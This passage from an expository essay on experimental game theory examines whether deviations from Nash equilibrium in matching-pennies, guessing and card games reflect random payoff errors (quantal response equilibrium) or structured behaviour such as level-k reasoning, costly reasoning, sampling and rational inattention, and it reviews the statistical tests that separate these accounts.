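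Independent errors can shift play in one direction, as a made-up result in the matching-pennies game shows. Suppose that 16 percent of Column players chose Left, as in Virginia, but that 90 percent of Row players chose Bottom. Bottom was worth 11.2 cents less than Top, so this would seem to contradict any theory in which people favour better actions. But suppose the error on Top is always zero, and the error on Bottom is +20 cents with probability 0.9 and −180 cents with probability 0.1. The error on Bottom averages zero, since 0.9 × 20 = 0.1 × 180. Nine times in ten it outweighs Top's advantage, so Row chooses Bottom 90 percent of the time. The two errors are independent because the error on Top never varies. A similar pair of errors can explain Column's choices, which makes the whole result a QRE.

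The same trick works when the two errors have identical distributions but are not independent. For example, the error on Top could be a random number of cents, uniformly distributed between 0 and 200. The error on Bottom would be that number plus 20, minus 200 if the total passes 200. Both errors are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 200, and subtracting 100 from each gives them an average of zero. The error on Bottom is 20 cents higher than the error on Top 90 percent of the time and 180 cents lower the rest of the time, so Row again chooses Bottom 90 percent of the time.

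In both constructions the errors average zero but nearly always favour Bottom, so they amount to a preference for Bottom that the experimenter has built into them.

### What i.i.d. errors rule out

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote their 2005 paper in response to an early draft of this result. They accepted the proof and added two similar constructions, but argued that sensible restrictions on the errors give the theory plenty of empirical content. For example, if two errors are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the larger. Players must then choose the better of two actions at least half the time, so they cannot choose Bottom 90 percent of the time when Top pays more.

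That fact excludes most outcomes of the 320-cent game without any formula for the errors. If Column plays Left more than 12.5 percent of the time, Top is the better action for Row, so Row must play it more than half the time. Right is then better for Column, so Left must stay below 50 percent. A Left rate below 12.5 percent leads to a contradiction. The remaining outcomes have Top above 50 percent and Left between 12.5 and 50 percent, which is 3/16, or about 19 percent, of all possible combinations. The same reasoning leaves about 20 percent in the 44-cent game. In the 80-cent game it leaves only the outcome in which both players choose each action half the time.

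The Virginia results fall inside the permitted area in both lopsided games, and close to the point in the third. Two outcomes picked at random would both land in their areas about once in 26 tries. The result in the 320-cent game is only just inside, though. With one fewer Left choice, Bottom would have been the better action, and i.i.d. payoff errors could not have explained a Row group that played Top 96 percent of the time.

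Goeree and colleagues then dropped the errors altogether and set conditions directly on how choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs. An equilibrium that meets all four conditions is a regular QRE:

- Every action has some chance of being chosen.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- When the payoff of one action rises and the others stay the same, players choose that action more often.
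- Players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

These conditions are enough to prove the own-payoff effect in matching pennies. Suppose Row's prize rises but Row does not play Top more often. Column responds only to Row's play, so Column will play Left at least as often as before. Top is then worth more to Row, because the prize is bigger and Left is no rarer, so by the third condition Row must play Top more often. This contradicts the supposition, so Top must become more common and Left less common.

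Payoff errors satisfy the fourth condition whenever they are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions does not change their joint distribution. Errors that are i.i.d. are always interchangeable, but errors that share a common component, such as a player's mood on the day, can also be interchangeable without being independent.

The assumption of i.i.d. errors excludes a lot in some games and little in others, so Goeree and colleagues go too far when their later primer calls the criticism "irrelevant" because virtually every application of QRE makes that assumption. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, i.i.d. errors permit any rate of cooperation below one half. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player in which even logit QRE, above a certain precision, does little more than rule out one unattractive action and require the equilibrium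 action to be at least as common as the remaining one. The general limits get tighter with more actions. If each player has K actions, i.i.d. errors permit at most 1/K! of the possible outcomes, or 1/6 for three actions and 1/24 for four.

The assumption that errors are i.i.d. can also be wrong. Haile and colleagues point out that similar actions may have similar errors, and that larger payoffs may have larger ones. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3. The errors are independent and normally distributed, but the error on the worst option has a variance of 10 and the other two have a variance of 0.01. The player then almost never picks the middle option, and picks the worst one about a quarter of the time. (They put the figure at about half, which would need a far larger variance.) They knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour. But *Statistical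 Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) drops the i.i.d. assumption on the ground that it can lead to predictions far from observed play. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) examines a question the 2005 paper left open, whether payoff errors that respect the fourth condition can produce every regular QRE. They can in lopsided matching pennies, but the outcomes they produce may differ from the set of regular QRE when some player has three or more actions.

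The Beijing data show that i.i.d. errors can fail in practice. In the 320-cent game of *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, 27 percent of Column players chose Left, which made Top worth about 46 cents more to Row than Bottom. Row still split about evenly, which implies very noisy choices. But that even split made Column's two actions worth almost the same, so the 27 percent implies that Column responded very sharply to a tiny difference. If Row's true rate of choosing Top was 53 percent, Column's λ would have to be about 160 times Row's. If it was below 50 percent, Left was the better action and no i.i.d. errors fit. Part of the reason may be that Column players were still learning. They moved toward equilibrium over the 50 rounds, whereas a QRE describes play after beliefs have settled.

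Haile and colleagues are right about the logic, and their result applies to any claim that deviations are noise, not only to QRE. Independence alone does not make the noise hypothesis testable, although it is usually thought to. The errors of +20 and −180 cents were independent, but errors must also have the same distribution for every action. Noise that meets both requirements makes predictions that data can contradict, whereas noise that may favour particular actions in particular games can reproduce any structure. Goeree and colleagues are right that experimenters nearly always assume the stricter kind of noise. But many experimenters also estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which restores some of the freedom that this assumption removes.

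A regular deviation therefore does not rule out independent errors. Choice errors around the Nash equilibrium would keep Row at 50 percent for every size of prize, so the rise from 8 to 96 percent refutes them. Payoff errors predict a rise even though they are independent, have no direction and do not depend on the game. A deviation counts against payoff errors only if it breaks the ordering of choices by payoff, as the Beijing results may do, or changes between games in a way that no single distribution of errors allows.

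## How could limited computation shift play in one direction?

In a QRE, players make mistakes when they choose, but they know exactly how often everyone else makes them. Calculating those rates for the matching-pennies game took several rounds of substitution into two equations, and probably no one in the Virginia laboratory did this in their head. Another explanation of the residual is that people stop calculating before they reach the classical solution, and where they stop determines which side of it they end up on.

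Herbert Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* is the classic statement of the idea. Economists usually assumed that people could compare every option and foresee every consequence. Simon proposed that people, who have limited information and limited ability to compute, look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and sell to a buyer who offers at least that much, without working out the best selling strategy. Economists call this view bounded rationality.

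Teo builds on this idea by reading the residual as a sign of limited computation, but applies that explanation too broadly. One of Teo's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In theory the responder accepts any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total. Seeing that some money is more than none takes hardly any computation, so a dislike of unfair treatment explains these rejections better than limited computation does.

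The claim is more useful with a model of what people do in place of the full calculation.

### Stopping after a few steps

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because if anyone picks a higher number, someone could do better by going lower.

Level-k thinking is reasoning that stops after k steps of best response from a simple starting guess. Level-0 players pick without thinking about the others, and their choices average about 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. After k steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)^k, which gets closer to the equilibrium of 0 with each step but never reaches it in a finite number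 of steps.

Limited reasoning therefore produces residuals above zero, but so would any other cause of deviation, because the equilibrium is at the bottom of the range. The numbers people pick are better evidence. Nagel (1995) ran the game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* with 166 people in groups of 15 to 18, using three multipliers. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13.

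| Multiplier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average choice in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.1 |
| 2/3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.7 |
| 4/3 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.1 |

Choice errors could produce the average of 36.7 if 73 percent of choices were random and the rest were at the equilibrium of 0. But then about 18 of the 67 people who played with the two-thirds multiplier should have picked exactly 0, and none did. With the two lower multipliers, almost half of all first choices fell in zones around the level-1 and level-2 numbers, and few fell in the gap between those zones. Errors that depend on payoffs wouldn't produce these clusters either, because neighbouring numbers have similar chances of winning and should be about equally popular. People also naturally favour some of the level-k numbers, such as 25 and 33, but that alone doesn't explain why the clusters moved when the multiplier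 changed.

The clusters are loose, however. For the two-thirds multiplier, Nagel's zones include 30 to 37 and 20 to 25, and all the zones together cover 63 percent of the whole numbers from 13 to 50. In the first round, choices fell inside the zones significantly more often than the zones' width would predict, for every multiplier. In later rounds, Nagel measured steps from the previous round's average and found no significant clustering. Choices fell toward 0 over the rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps.

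The best choice in the first round with the two-thirds multiplier was about 25, so anyone who played the equilibrium would have lost. A choice of 22 could come from someone who can reason only two steps ahead, or from someone who can solve the whole game and correctly expects that the others won't. Level-k models describe what a player believes about opponents, and the player's own limited computation is only one possible source of those beliefs.

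### The same steps in matching pennies

Level-k thinking also predicts the direction of the deviations in the Virginia matching-pennies games, and roughly their size. Suppose a level-0 player chooses each action half the time. In the 320-cent game, a level-1 Row player then expects 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom, and so plays Top. A level-1 Column player expects 60 cents from either action and might choose either. A level-2 Row player expects Column to split evenly, and so also plays Top. A level-2 Column player expects Row to play Top, and so plays Right.

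If a third of the players are at level 1, the rest are at level 2, and indifferent players split evenly, the predictions are as follows.

| Row's top-left payoff | Level-k: Top, Left | Logit QRE (λ = 0.02): Top, Left | Observed: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | 0%, 83% | 42%, 53% | 8%, 80% |
| 80 cents | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 cents | 100%, 17% | 83%, 37% | 96%, 16% |

The one-third share comes from fitting Column's choices after the fact. The predictions for Row don't depend on it, because both levels of Row player choose the same action. Level-k thinking comes closer to Row's choices in both lopsided games than the logit QRE does, because its Row players wrongly expect Column to split evenly. But it describes how people play a game for the first time, so it applies poorly to the Beijing players, who had 50 rounds to learn.

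### Exact guesses in sixteen games

One choice per person rarely identifies a rule, because many rules lead to the same action. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore had 88 people play 16 different guessing games in pairs, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Each player had a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and earned more the closer the guess came to the target multiplied by the partner's guess. In these two games, a player with a target of 0.7 faced a partner who could guess from 100 to 900:

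| Own limits | Partner's target | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 900 | 1.3 | 350 | 546 | 318.5 | 300 |
| 300 to 500 | 1.5 | 350 | 420 | 367.5 | 500 |

A level-1 player multiplies the middle of the partner's range, 500, by 0.7. The equilibrium depends on whether the product of the two targets is below or above 1. In the first game the product is 0.91, so repeated best responses lower both guesses until one player reaches a lower limit. In the second it is 1.05, so the guesses rise until one player reaches an upper limit.

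Random guesses would deviate in the same direction as level-k guesses in both games, since the equilibrium lies at the bottom of the player's range in one and at the top in the other. But random guesses would seldom be exactly 350. Of the 88 people, 43 matched one rule to within half a point in at least 7 of the 16 games. Of these 43, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Each game allowed at least 200 whole-number guesses, so a person guessing at random would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching a given rule seven or more times.

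The other 45 people were harder to place. Costa-Gomes and Crawford estimated which of seven rules, followed with errors, came closest to each person's guesses, and then checked the errors for a remaining pattern. They treated each of the 88 people's 16 guesses as an artificial rule, or "pseudotype". If the list of rules had left out something several people were doing, those people's guesses would match one another more closely than they matched any listed rule. They found five such clusters with 11 members in total. For another 15 people, the estimated rule did no better against the pseudotypes than would be expected by chance. Setting aside these people and four others left 30 of the 88, about a third, unclassified. Of the 58 who kept a rule, 44 were level 1 or level 2.

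This test comes close to directly distinguishing noise from structure, because it examines the errors the model leaves unexplained. For most people, those errors did not seem to depend on the payoff lost, since letting the model make larger losses rarer than smaller ones significantly improved the fit for only about a third of the subjects.

The eight people who usually made equilibrium guesses deviated 44 times in the nine games where the equilibrium and level-3 guesses differ, always in the direction of the level-3 guess. This is probably not further structure, though Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that these people mixed the two rules. In all nine games the equilibrium is at the end of the range of sensible guesses, meaning those for which no other guess is better whatever the partner does, so any sensible deviation had to go in that direction.

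In a separate treatment, Costa-Gomes and Crawford taught people a rule and paid them to play against a computer whose guesses made that rule the best reply. After this training, a large majority could find equilibrium guesses, although the level-k rules seemed much easier. So most people can do the computation, and if it limits their ordinary play, it is because they don't think of the calculation or don't find it worth the effort.

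### Does a person have a level?

If levels measured a person's capacity to reason, someone at level 2 in one game should be at level 2 in the next, or at least rank above the people who were at level 1. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this with four new "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six two-person guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's design. People's levels were fairly consistent across the undercutting games and not at all across the guessing games. A person's level in one kind of game did not predict their level in the other, and their rank in one did not predict their rank in the other. Quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly did not predict levels either.

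Exact matches were also much rarer than in the original experiment. Georganas and colleagues suspect that a difference in instructions explains this, since Costa-Gomes and Crawford had required everyone to pass a test on working out best responses before playing. If so, the test may have taught people the rule that the experiment then detected.

Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the partner did. Anyone at level 1 or above should pick such a guess, but very few people did, and overall play barely changed. Most people in that game can't have been best responding to any belief, so counting their steps of reasoning is meaningless. The researchers conclude that people have several rules of thumb and that features of the game trigger particular ones.

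The starting guess is a second weakness. In the guessing game 50 is a natural place to begin, but other games offer no obvious equivalent, and a researcher who may choose a new starting point for every game can fit a wide range of results. Haile and colleagues made the same objection to QRE, where the free choice is the error distribution. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level‐0 Behavior?*, assumed that level-0 players respond only to how the experimenter labels the options, and tested the resulting predictions across three kinds of game that used the same labels. The data did not confirm them.

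Data on people's beliefs can help identify their level of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which 394 students chose a complete strategy before each match and, in the first and last matches, also stated what strategies they expected others to choose. Two people might both choose to defect in every round, one because she thinks others pick strategies at random (level 1) and the other because she expects them always to defect (level 2). Their choices alone would not distinguish them. Using both choices and stated beliefs, Gill and Rosokha could classify a substantial fraction of their subjects as level 1 or level 2.

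### When another step costs too much

Levels might vary between games because the effort and the reward vary. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, assume that people act as if they compare the cost of one more step of reasoning with its value. Costs depend on the person and the kind of game, and values on the payoffs. Reasoning stops at the first step k for which

cost(k) ≤ value(k) and cost(k + 1) > value(k + 1).

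The player looks only one step ahead, since nobody can weigh up thoughts they haven't had yet.

They apply this to a game in which two people each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets a bonus of 20 tokens or more, and two players who choose the same number get 10 extra each. Someone who ignores the other player picks 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on down to the equilibrium at 11. If the first four steps take effort equivalent to 2, 6, 12 and 20 tokens, and each step seems worth 10, the player stops after two steps and can reason as far as 18. If a larger bonus raises the value of a step to 15, the player takes a third step and can reason as far as 17. The effort need not keep rising, because a player who notices the pattern may find all further steps effortless and go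 straight to 11.

A player's choice depends on how far they expect the opponent to reason, as well as on how far they can reason themselves. Someone who can reason three steps but expects an opponent to reason only one will choose 18, the best reply to 19. A player facing a cleverer opponent can do no better than reason as many steps as they can.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 students in Barcelona. They raised the bonus in some rounds, and they told students that their opponent was from the sciences or the humanities, or had scored high or low on a test. Students reasoned further when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated, and the opponent mattered more when the bonus was small. Payoff errors might also explain the effect of the bonus, because a larger bonus changes the expected payoff of almost every number. The effect of the opponent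 is harder to explain this way, because changing an opponent's label doesn't change the payoffs. A model of payoff errors would need a separate precision for each group of opponents.

The model doesn't settle whether a person's depth of reasoning is stable across games. Its reasoning costs carry over only between games with the same chain of reasoning, so it allows a person's depth to change in any way between different kinds of game. To get predictions for different games, Alaoui and Penta added assumptions about values and beliefs and set the one remaining parameter from one of Goeree and Holt's experiments. The model then closely predicted the results of the others.

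### Judging from a small sample

People who can't work out what others will do might watch what happens instead. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) describes players who try each action a fixed number of times against randomly drawn opponents, then choose the one that did best. Play is in equilibrium when these choices reproduce the mix of actions that the players sampled from.

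With one trial of each action, this equilibrium of the 320-cent game has Row playing Top 56 percent of the time and Column playing Left 44 percent. The direction is right, but the size of the prize hardly matters. Players compare only which action paid more in its single trial, so a prize of 100 cents would have the same effect as 320 cents.

In a variant that Osborne and Rubinstein published in 2003, players observe a few of their opponents' choices and choose the best response to that sample. Suppose each player sees five. Top is better for Row whenever Left makes up more than one eighth of Column's choices, so Row chooses Top after seeing even one Left. Column chooses Left when at most two of the five Row choices it sees are Top. In the resulting equilibrium, Row plays Top 67 percent of the time and Column plays Left 20 percent of the time.

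The samples in this example are accurate on average, and the players make no arithmetic mistakes. Play shifts because Column, judging from five observations, plays Left more than one-eighth of the time, which makes Top the better action for Row. Payoff errors shift Row's play in the same way. Play approaches the Nash equilibrium as samples grow or payoff errors shrink.

The two accounts make different predictions about stakes. Multiplying every payoff by five does not affect the choices of players who rely on samples, because it leaves the ranking of the actions in any sample unchanged. Logit QRE predicts that play will change, but McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for that prediction.

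### Paying for attention

The last account assumes that getting information takes effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked it out for choices among a few options in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). Their decision-maker doesn't know which option is best and can learn as much as desired, but each unit of information lowers the net payoff by κ. Information means a reduction in uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy.

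With two actions the argument takes a few lines. Suppose a player would choose Top half the time on average, over all the situations that might arise. Learning enough to choose it with probability p in the present situation costs

κ × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

This is zero at p = 1/2 and greatest when the choice is certain. If Top is worth D cents more than Bottom, each increase in p brings D times that increase in expected payoff. The player stops where the extra gain equals the extra cost, at D = κ ln[p / (1 − p)]. Solving for p gives

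p = 1 / (1 + exp(−D/κ)),

which is the logit formula with λ = 1/κ.

A precision of 0.02 for each cent of payoff therefore corresponds to an information cost of 50 cents per unit, or about 35 cents to settle a question with two equally likely answers. When Top is worth 79 cents more than Bottom, as it was in the logit QRE for that precision, a player who pays for attention chooses Top 83 percent of the time and spends about 12 cents on information. Certainty would cost another 23 cents and add 13 cents to the expected payoff, so the player rationally stops short of it.

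For any number of actions, the formula is

P(i) = w(i) exp(v(i)/κ) / Σ w(j) exp(v(j)/κ),

where v(i) is the payoff of action i, w(i) is how often the player would choose it on average over all possible situations, and the sum runs over all actions j. When the player has no reason in advance to favour any action, the weights are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary logit formula. If Row and Column both behave this way with κ at 50 cents, their play is exactly the logit QRE for a precision of 0.02.

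A good logit fit therefore can't show whether people make random errors in valuing their options or save mental effort. Estimating λ more precisely doesn't help, because both accounts use the same parameter under different names. Models that differ more can also be hard to tell apart. In *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, Lin (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which players had to infer a fact about themselves from what others did or failed to do. A model of limited reasoning, in which each player responds to a mixture of players at all lower levels of reasoning, fitted the data about as well as a QRE for games played in stages.

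The attention model applies only when players are uncertain, which limits its use in games. A player who already knew the payoffs and how often Column plays Left would have nothing to learn and would always choose Top. The model suits people who meet many unfamiliar games and can't tell at first glance which action is better. If they have learned from experience that rows with a large number are usually good choices, w(i) will be higher for Top from the start.

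Changing the list of actions can show whether a player makes payoff errors or saves effort on attention. Suppose two actions are equally good and the experimenter adds an exact copy of one. Independent payoff errors give each of the three actions a probability of one third, so the probability of choosing the copied action or its copy is two thirds, up from one half for the original alone. A player who saves effort on attention and recognises the copy has nothing new to investigate, so the probability for the pair stays at one half. Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, by giving the player a reason to look more closely. Payoff errors can't produce this increase if their distribution stays the same.

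### A residual that is not a correction

In these models, people don't compute the classical solution and then add something to it, although Teo suggests this by calling the residual an additive correction. A level-1 player in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two games follows the same rule and guesses 350 both times. The equilibrium is 300 in the first game and 500 in the second, so the residual is +50 and then −150. An experimenter could predict both residuals perfectly from the targets, but they differ only because the equilibrium changed, and the player never considered the equilibrium.

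Teo concedes that not every model has the additive form, and mentions quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which smooths the best response instead of adding to it. Predicting δ in a new game requires knowing which rule people follow there, and bounded rationality alone doesn't determine that rule.

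## Can independent payoff errors be tested without assuming their distribution?

Haile and colleagues proved that for any pattern of play in a single game, some distribution of payoff errors can reproduce it. It is harder for one distribution to reproduce play in several games at once. An experimenter can therefore test for payoff errors without knowing their distribution by changing only the payoffs, provided the distribution stays the same from game to game.

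Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. The test allows errors to favour particular actions and to be related across actions. It requires only that their joint distribution stay the same across games with the same actions but different payoffs. I.i.d. errors with the same distribution in every game are a special case, so data that fail the test rule them out too.

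### Why choices must follow payoffs

Suppose a player picks, in each game, the action with the highest total of expected payoff and error. Let V(A) be the average of that highest total in game A. Now the payoffs change to those of game B, and the player lazily sticks to the old choices, taking for each draw of the errors whatever would have been best in A. The average total is then V(A) plus the change in each action's expected payoff, weighted by how often the player chose it in A. Choosing afresh can't do worse, so

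V(B) ≥ V(A) + Σ [u(j, B) − u(j, A)] × π(j, A),

where u(j, A) is the expected payoff of action j in game A, π(j, A) is the probability of choosing it, and the sum runs over the actions. The same inequality holds for the step from B back to A. Adding the two makes V(A) and V(B) cancel, which leaves

Σ [u(j, B) − u(j, A)] × [π(j, A) − π(j, B)] ≤ 0.

The cancellation works for any sequence of games that ends where it began, and the resulting inequalities are called cyclic monotonicity. The cancellation requires the errors to have the same distribution in every game. If that distribution changed with the payoffs, the player's choices in the old game would give no information about what the player could get in the new one.

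With two actions, checking pairs of games is enough. The inequality then requires that players choose Top at least as often when its payoff rises relative to Bottom's.

In Goeree and Holt's three matching-pennies games, players in each role chose an action more often when its payoff advantage was larger, as the test requires. Given how Column played, Top was worth 4.8 cents less than Bottom in the 44-cent game, 1.6 cents less in the 80-cent game and 11.2 cents more in the 320-cent game, and Row chose it 8, 48 and 96 percent of the time. Left's advantage for Column fell from 33.6 cents to 1.6 to −36.8, and Column's choices of Left fell from 80 percent to 48 to 16. One error distribution for Row and another for Column can therefore account for all three games. Three games make a weak test, though, because frequencies in a random order would pass for a given role one time in six.

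The inequality also rules out the errors of +20 and −180 cents that could make 90 percent of Row players choose Bottom in the 320-cent game. Bottom's payoff relative to Top's was 12.8 cents higher in the 80-cent game than in the 320-cent game, so the same errors would make at least 90 percent choose Bottom there, but 52 percent did in Virginia.

### Four card games in Irvine

Melo and colleagues ran their own experiment because published ones seldom had the same people play several suitable games. Row and Column each choose one of three cards: 1, 2 or Joker. In Game 1, Row wins if both choose the Joker or if they choose different number cards, and Column wins otherwise. The winner gets 30 units and the loser gets 10, with 100 units worth 90 cents. The other three games raise some of Row's payoffs and leave Column's unchanged. As in matching pennies, this changes Column's equilibrium mix but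 not Row's. In all four games, Row's equilibrium mix is to play each card one third of the time.

The subjects were 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each met a new random partner in every round, played both roles, and made 40 choices. Students in one session played Games 1 and 2, those in another played Games 2 and 3, and those in the last played all four.

The third column of this table gives the average payoff of each of Row's cards against the cards that Column players actually chose, and the last column gives the average payoff if Column chose each card equally often.

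| Game | Row's choices: 1, 2, Joker | Row's expected payoffs | Against an even Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27%, 35%, 38% | 16.2, 16.5, 17.3 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| 2 (both Joker pays Row 55) | 25%, 30%, 44% | 18.8, 17.2, 19.1 | 16.7, 16.7, 25.0 |
| 3 (matching number cards pay Row 25) | 34%, 46%, 20% | 20.3, 20.0, 18.4 | 21.7, 21.7, 16.7 |
| 4 (both 1 pays Row 20) | 47%, 22%, 31% | 17.8, 19.7, 17.3 | 20.0, 16.7, 16.7 |

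Between Games 1 and 4, the expected payoff of card 1 rose by 1.65 units, that of card 2 rose by 3.24, and that of the Joker fell by 0.02. Card 2 gained most, yet Row players chose it much less. The inequality gives

1.65 × (0.273 − 0.473) + 3.24 × (0.349 − 0.220) − 0.02 × (0.378 − 0.307) ≈ +0.09,

where payoff errors with a fixed distribution require zero or less.

Card 1's improved payoff seems to have attracted Row players, and Column players anticipated this. They cut their use of card 2, which loses to Row's card 1, from 31 to 15 percent, and chose card 1 almost half the time. Row's best reply was then card 2, but only 22 percent of Row players chose it.

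### Who fails the test

Four games give 20 inequalities for each role. The test divides each violation by its standard error, squares it and adds up the results. The total for the pooled data was 68.2, a clear rejection against the 5 percent critical value of 30.0. The entire total came from Row players, since Column players violated none of the inequalities.

Melo and colleagues suggest that Row players reacted to changes in their own payoffs between games and missed the counterintuitive prediction that a bigger prize for Row should mainly change what Column does. The published frequencies allow a more specific guess. Seven of Row's 20 inequalities fail, all involving Game 4. If we assume instead that Row players expect Column to play each card a third of the time, all 20 hold. This is the belief of a level-1 player, and it makes Row's most popular card the best one, or tied for best, in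 every game. It is easy to pick such a belief after seeing the data, but the result suggests that the assumption that players know how often their opponents choose each action failed in Irvine, and that payoff errors around a wrong belief would fit the data.

The results for individuals look more favorable to QRE. Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, using the student's own play in the other role as a guide to his or her beliefs. They rejected the hypothesis for 29 of the 96 students at the 5 percent level, and they emphasize the other two thirds. But if all 96 had made payoff errors of the permitted kind, a 5 percent test should have rejected the hypothesis for only about five.

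Failing to reject means little here, because a student who made 40 choices, split between two roles and two or four games, leaves only a handful from which to estimate each set of three frequencies. Melo and colleagues used at least 1,000 choices in the simulations showing that their test detects violations. The average student violated 42 percent of the inequalities, whereas someone whose choices were unrelated to payoffs would violate about half.

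Several other assumptions could be at fault. The calculation assumes that players' utility equals their money payoff and that the data come from one equilibrium. Melo and colleagues recomputed the pooled test with risk aversion ranging from none to very strong, and the result did not change. They note that payoffs in these games differ too little for risk aversion to matter much, so the result may not carry over to games with larger differences.

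### Does a mixed group break the rule?

Melo and colleagues conclude that QRE becomes more plausible once people are allowed to differ, and they cite a theorem from Golman (2011), *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*. Golman asked whether one hypothetical player, with a single distribution of errors, could represent a population whose members have different distributions. Such a player nearly always exists, but in games with enough actions its errors can't be i.i.d., even if every member's errors are.

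An example with two actions shows how a mixed group distorts a fitted model. Suppose half the people have a λ of 0.01 for each cent of payoff and half have 0.1. When one action is 10 cents better, the group chooses it 63 percent of the time, and a logit model with one λ gives an estimate of 0.052. When it is 100 cents better, the group chooses it 87 percent of the time, and the estimate falls to 0.019. The group seems to get noisier as the stakes grow, although nobody's λ has changed. This may partly explain why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found so little support for the logit prediction about stakes. Golman reports that a model with one λ makes people look less rational than they are on average.

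Still, this does not explain the rejection in Irvine, because the test never assumed i.i.d. errors. If each person satisfies the inequality and everyone plays both games against the same opponents, adding their inequalities gives the group's inequality. Differences between people therefore can't produce a violation as long as the same people play every game. But in Irvine only the last session played Game 4, so the comparisons that failed were between that session's choices and averages taken mostly from other students. Those students may have had different error distributions, and the pooled data cannot separate this explanation from the one about beliefs.

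Golman also proved that if every member of a group chooses better actions more often than worse ones, and chooses an action more often when its payoff rises, so does the single player who stands in for the group. Pooled data that break either rule are therefore evidence against payoff errors of the regular kind, however much people differ.

### Letting people value money differently

The test by Melo and colleagues requires knowing how much players value each payoff. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, also removed this requirement. They first vary only the opponent's payoffs. Because the player's own payoffs stay fixed, the difference in expected value between the player's two actions changes linearly with the opponent's choice frequency, however the player values money. The way the player's choices respond to this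 change reveals the error distribution. If repeating the procedure with a different prize for the player reveals a different distribution, the player's payoff errors don't come from a fixed distribution.

Their simulations show that wrongly assuming players are risk neutral can lead a test to reject QRE even when QRE holds. They generated choices by mildly risk-averse players in a QRE and then tested them as if the players were risk neutral. With 2,000 rounds of data, a test that should have rejected QRE 5 percent of the time rejected it between 94 and 100 percent of the time.

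In the experiment, 50 people in each role played 200 rounds of matching pennies with changing prizes. Under the standard assumptions, the test rejected quantal response for 70 percent of participants. When the value of money and the error distribution were both left unspecified, it rejected quantal response for 30 percent. Low power is a weaker objection here than in Irvine, because the test for individuals performed well in simulations with 200 choices. It rejected quantal response for more than 90 percent of level-1 and level-2 players, whose beliefs about their opponents were wrong, and wrongly rejected it for 8 to 13 percent of players who responded to their opponents' actual play. Most participants therefore probably behaved as if they had a fixed error distribution.

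However, the average error was significantly above zero, because participants tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. This bias is predictable, but the test does not detect it because it is the same in every game. There were also more very small and very large errors than the logit formula implies, and fewer in between.

### Asking players what they expect

All these tests use choices, which cannot always show where the noise enters. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, proposed the reverse of QRE, a model in which players always choose the best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs vary randomly around the truth. In lopsided matching pennies, the two models permit exactly the same choice frequencies, even across a series of such games, so an experimenter has to ask players what they believe to tell the models apart.

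Friedman and Ward designed their belief experiment, which showed how widely one person's answers range, for this purpose. They had 110 students play six versions of matching pennies in which Row's prize varied from 1 to 80 while all the other winning payoffs were 20. The payoffs were chances of winning $10, which is meant to make attitudes to risk irrelevant. Students chose an action each time they stated a belief, so one can see how their choices responded to their own beliefs at that moment.

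The students' choices changed gradually with their beliefs. In Column's role, where the two prizes were always equal, a student who thought Top one percentage point likelier than usual was 0.4 to 1 percentage point less likely to choose Left. This held even for beliefs at least 30 points away from the belief that would make the student indifferent. Someone who always tried to choose the best response but sometimes made a mistake would not show this gradual change there, so the finding supports payoff errors over choice errors.

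In 2019, Friedman and Ward reported two systematic violations of the standard assumptions. Row players chose the better action less than half the time over certain ranges of belief. Column players held badly biased beliefs. They expected Row to choose Top overwhelmingly when the prize was large and Bottom overwhelmingly when it was small, although Row's actual choices stayed fairly close to even.

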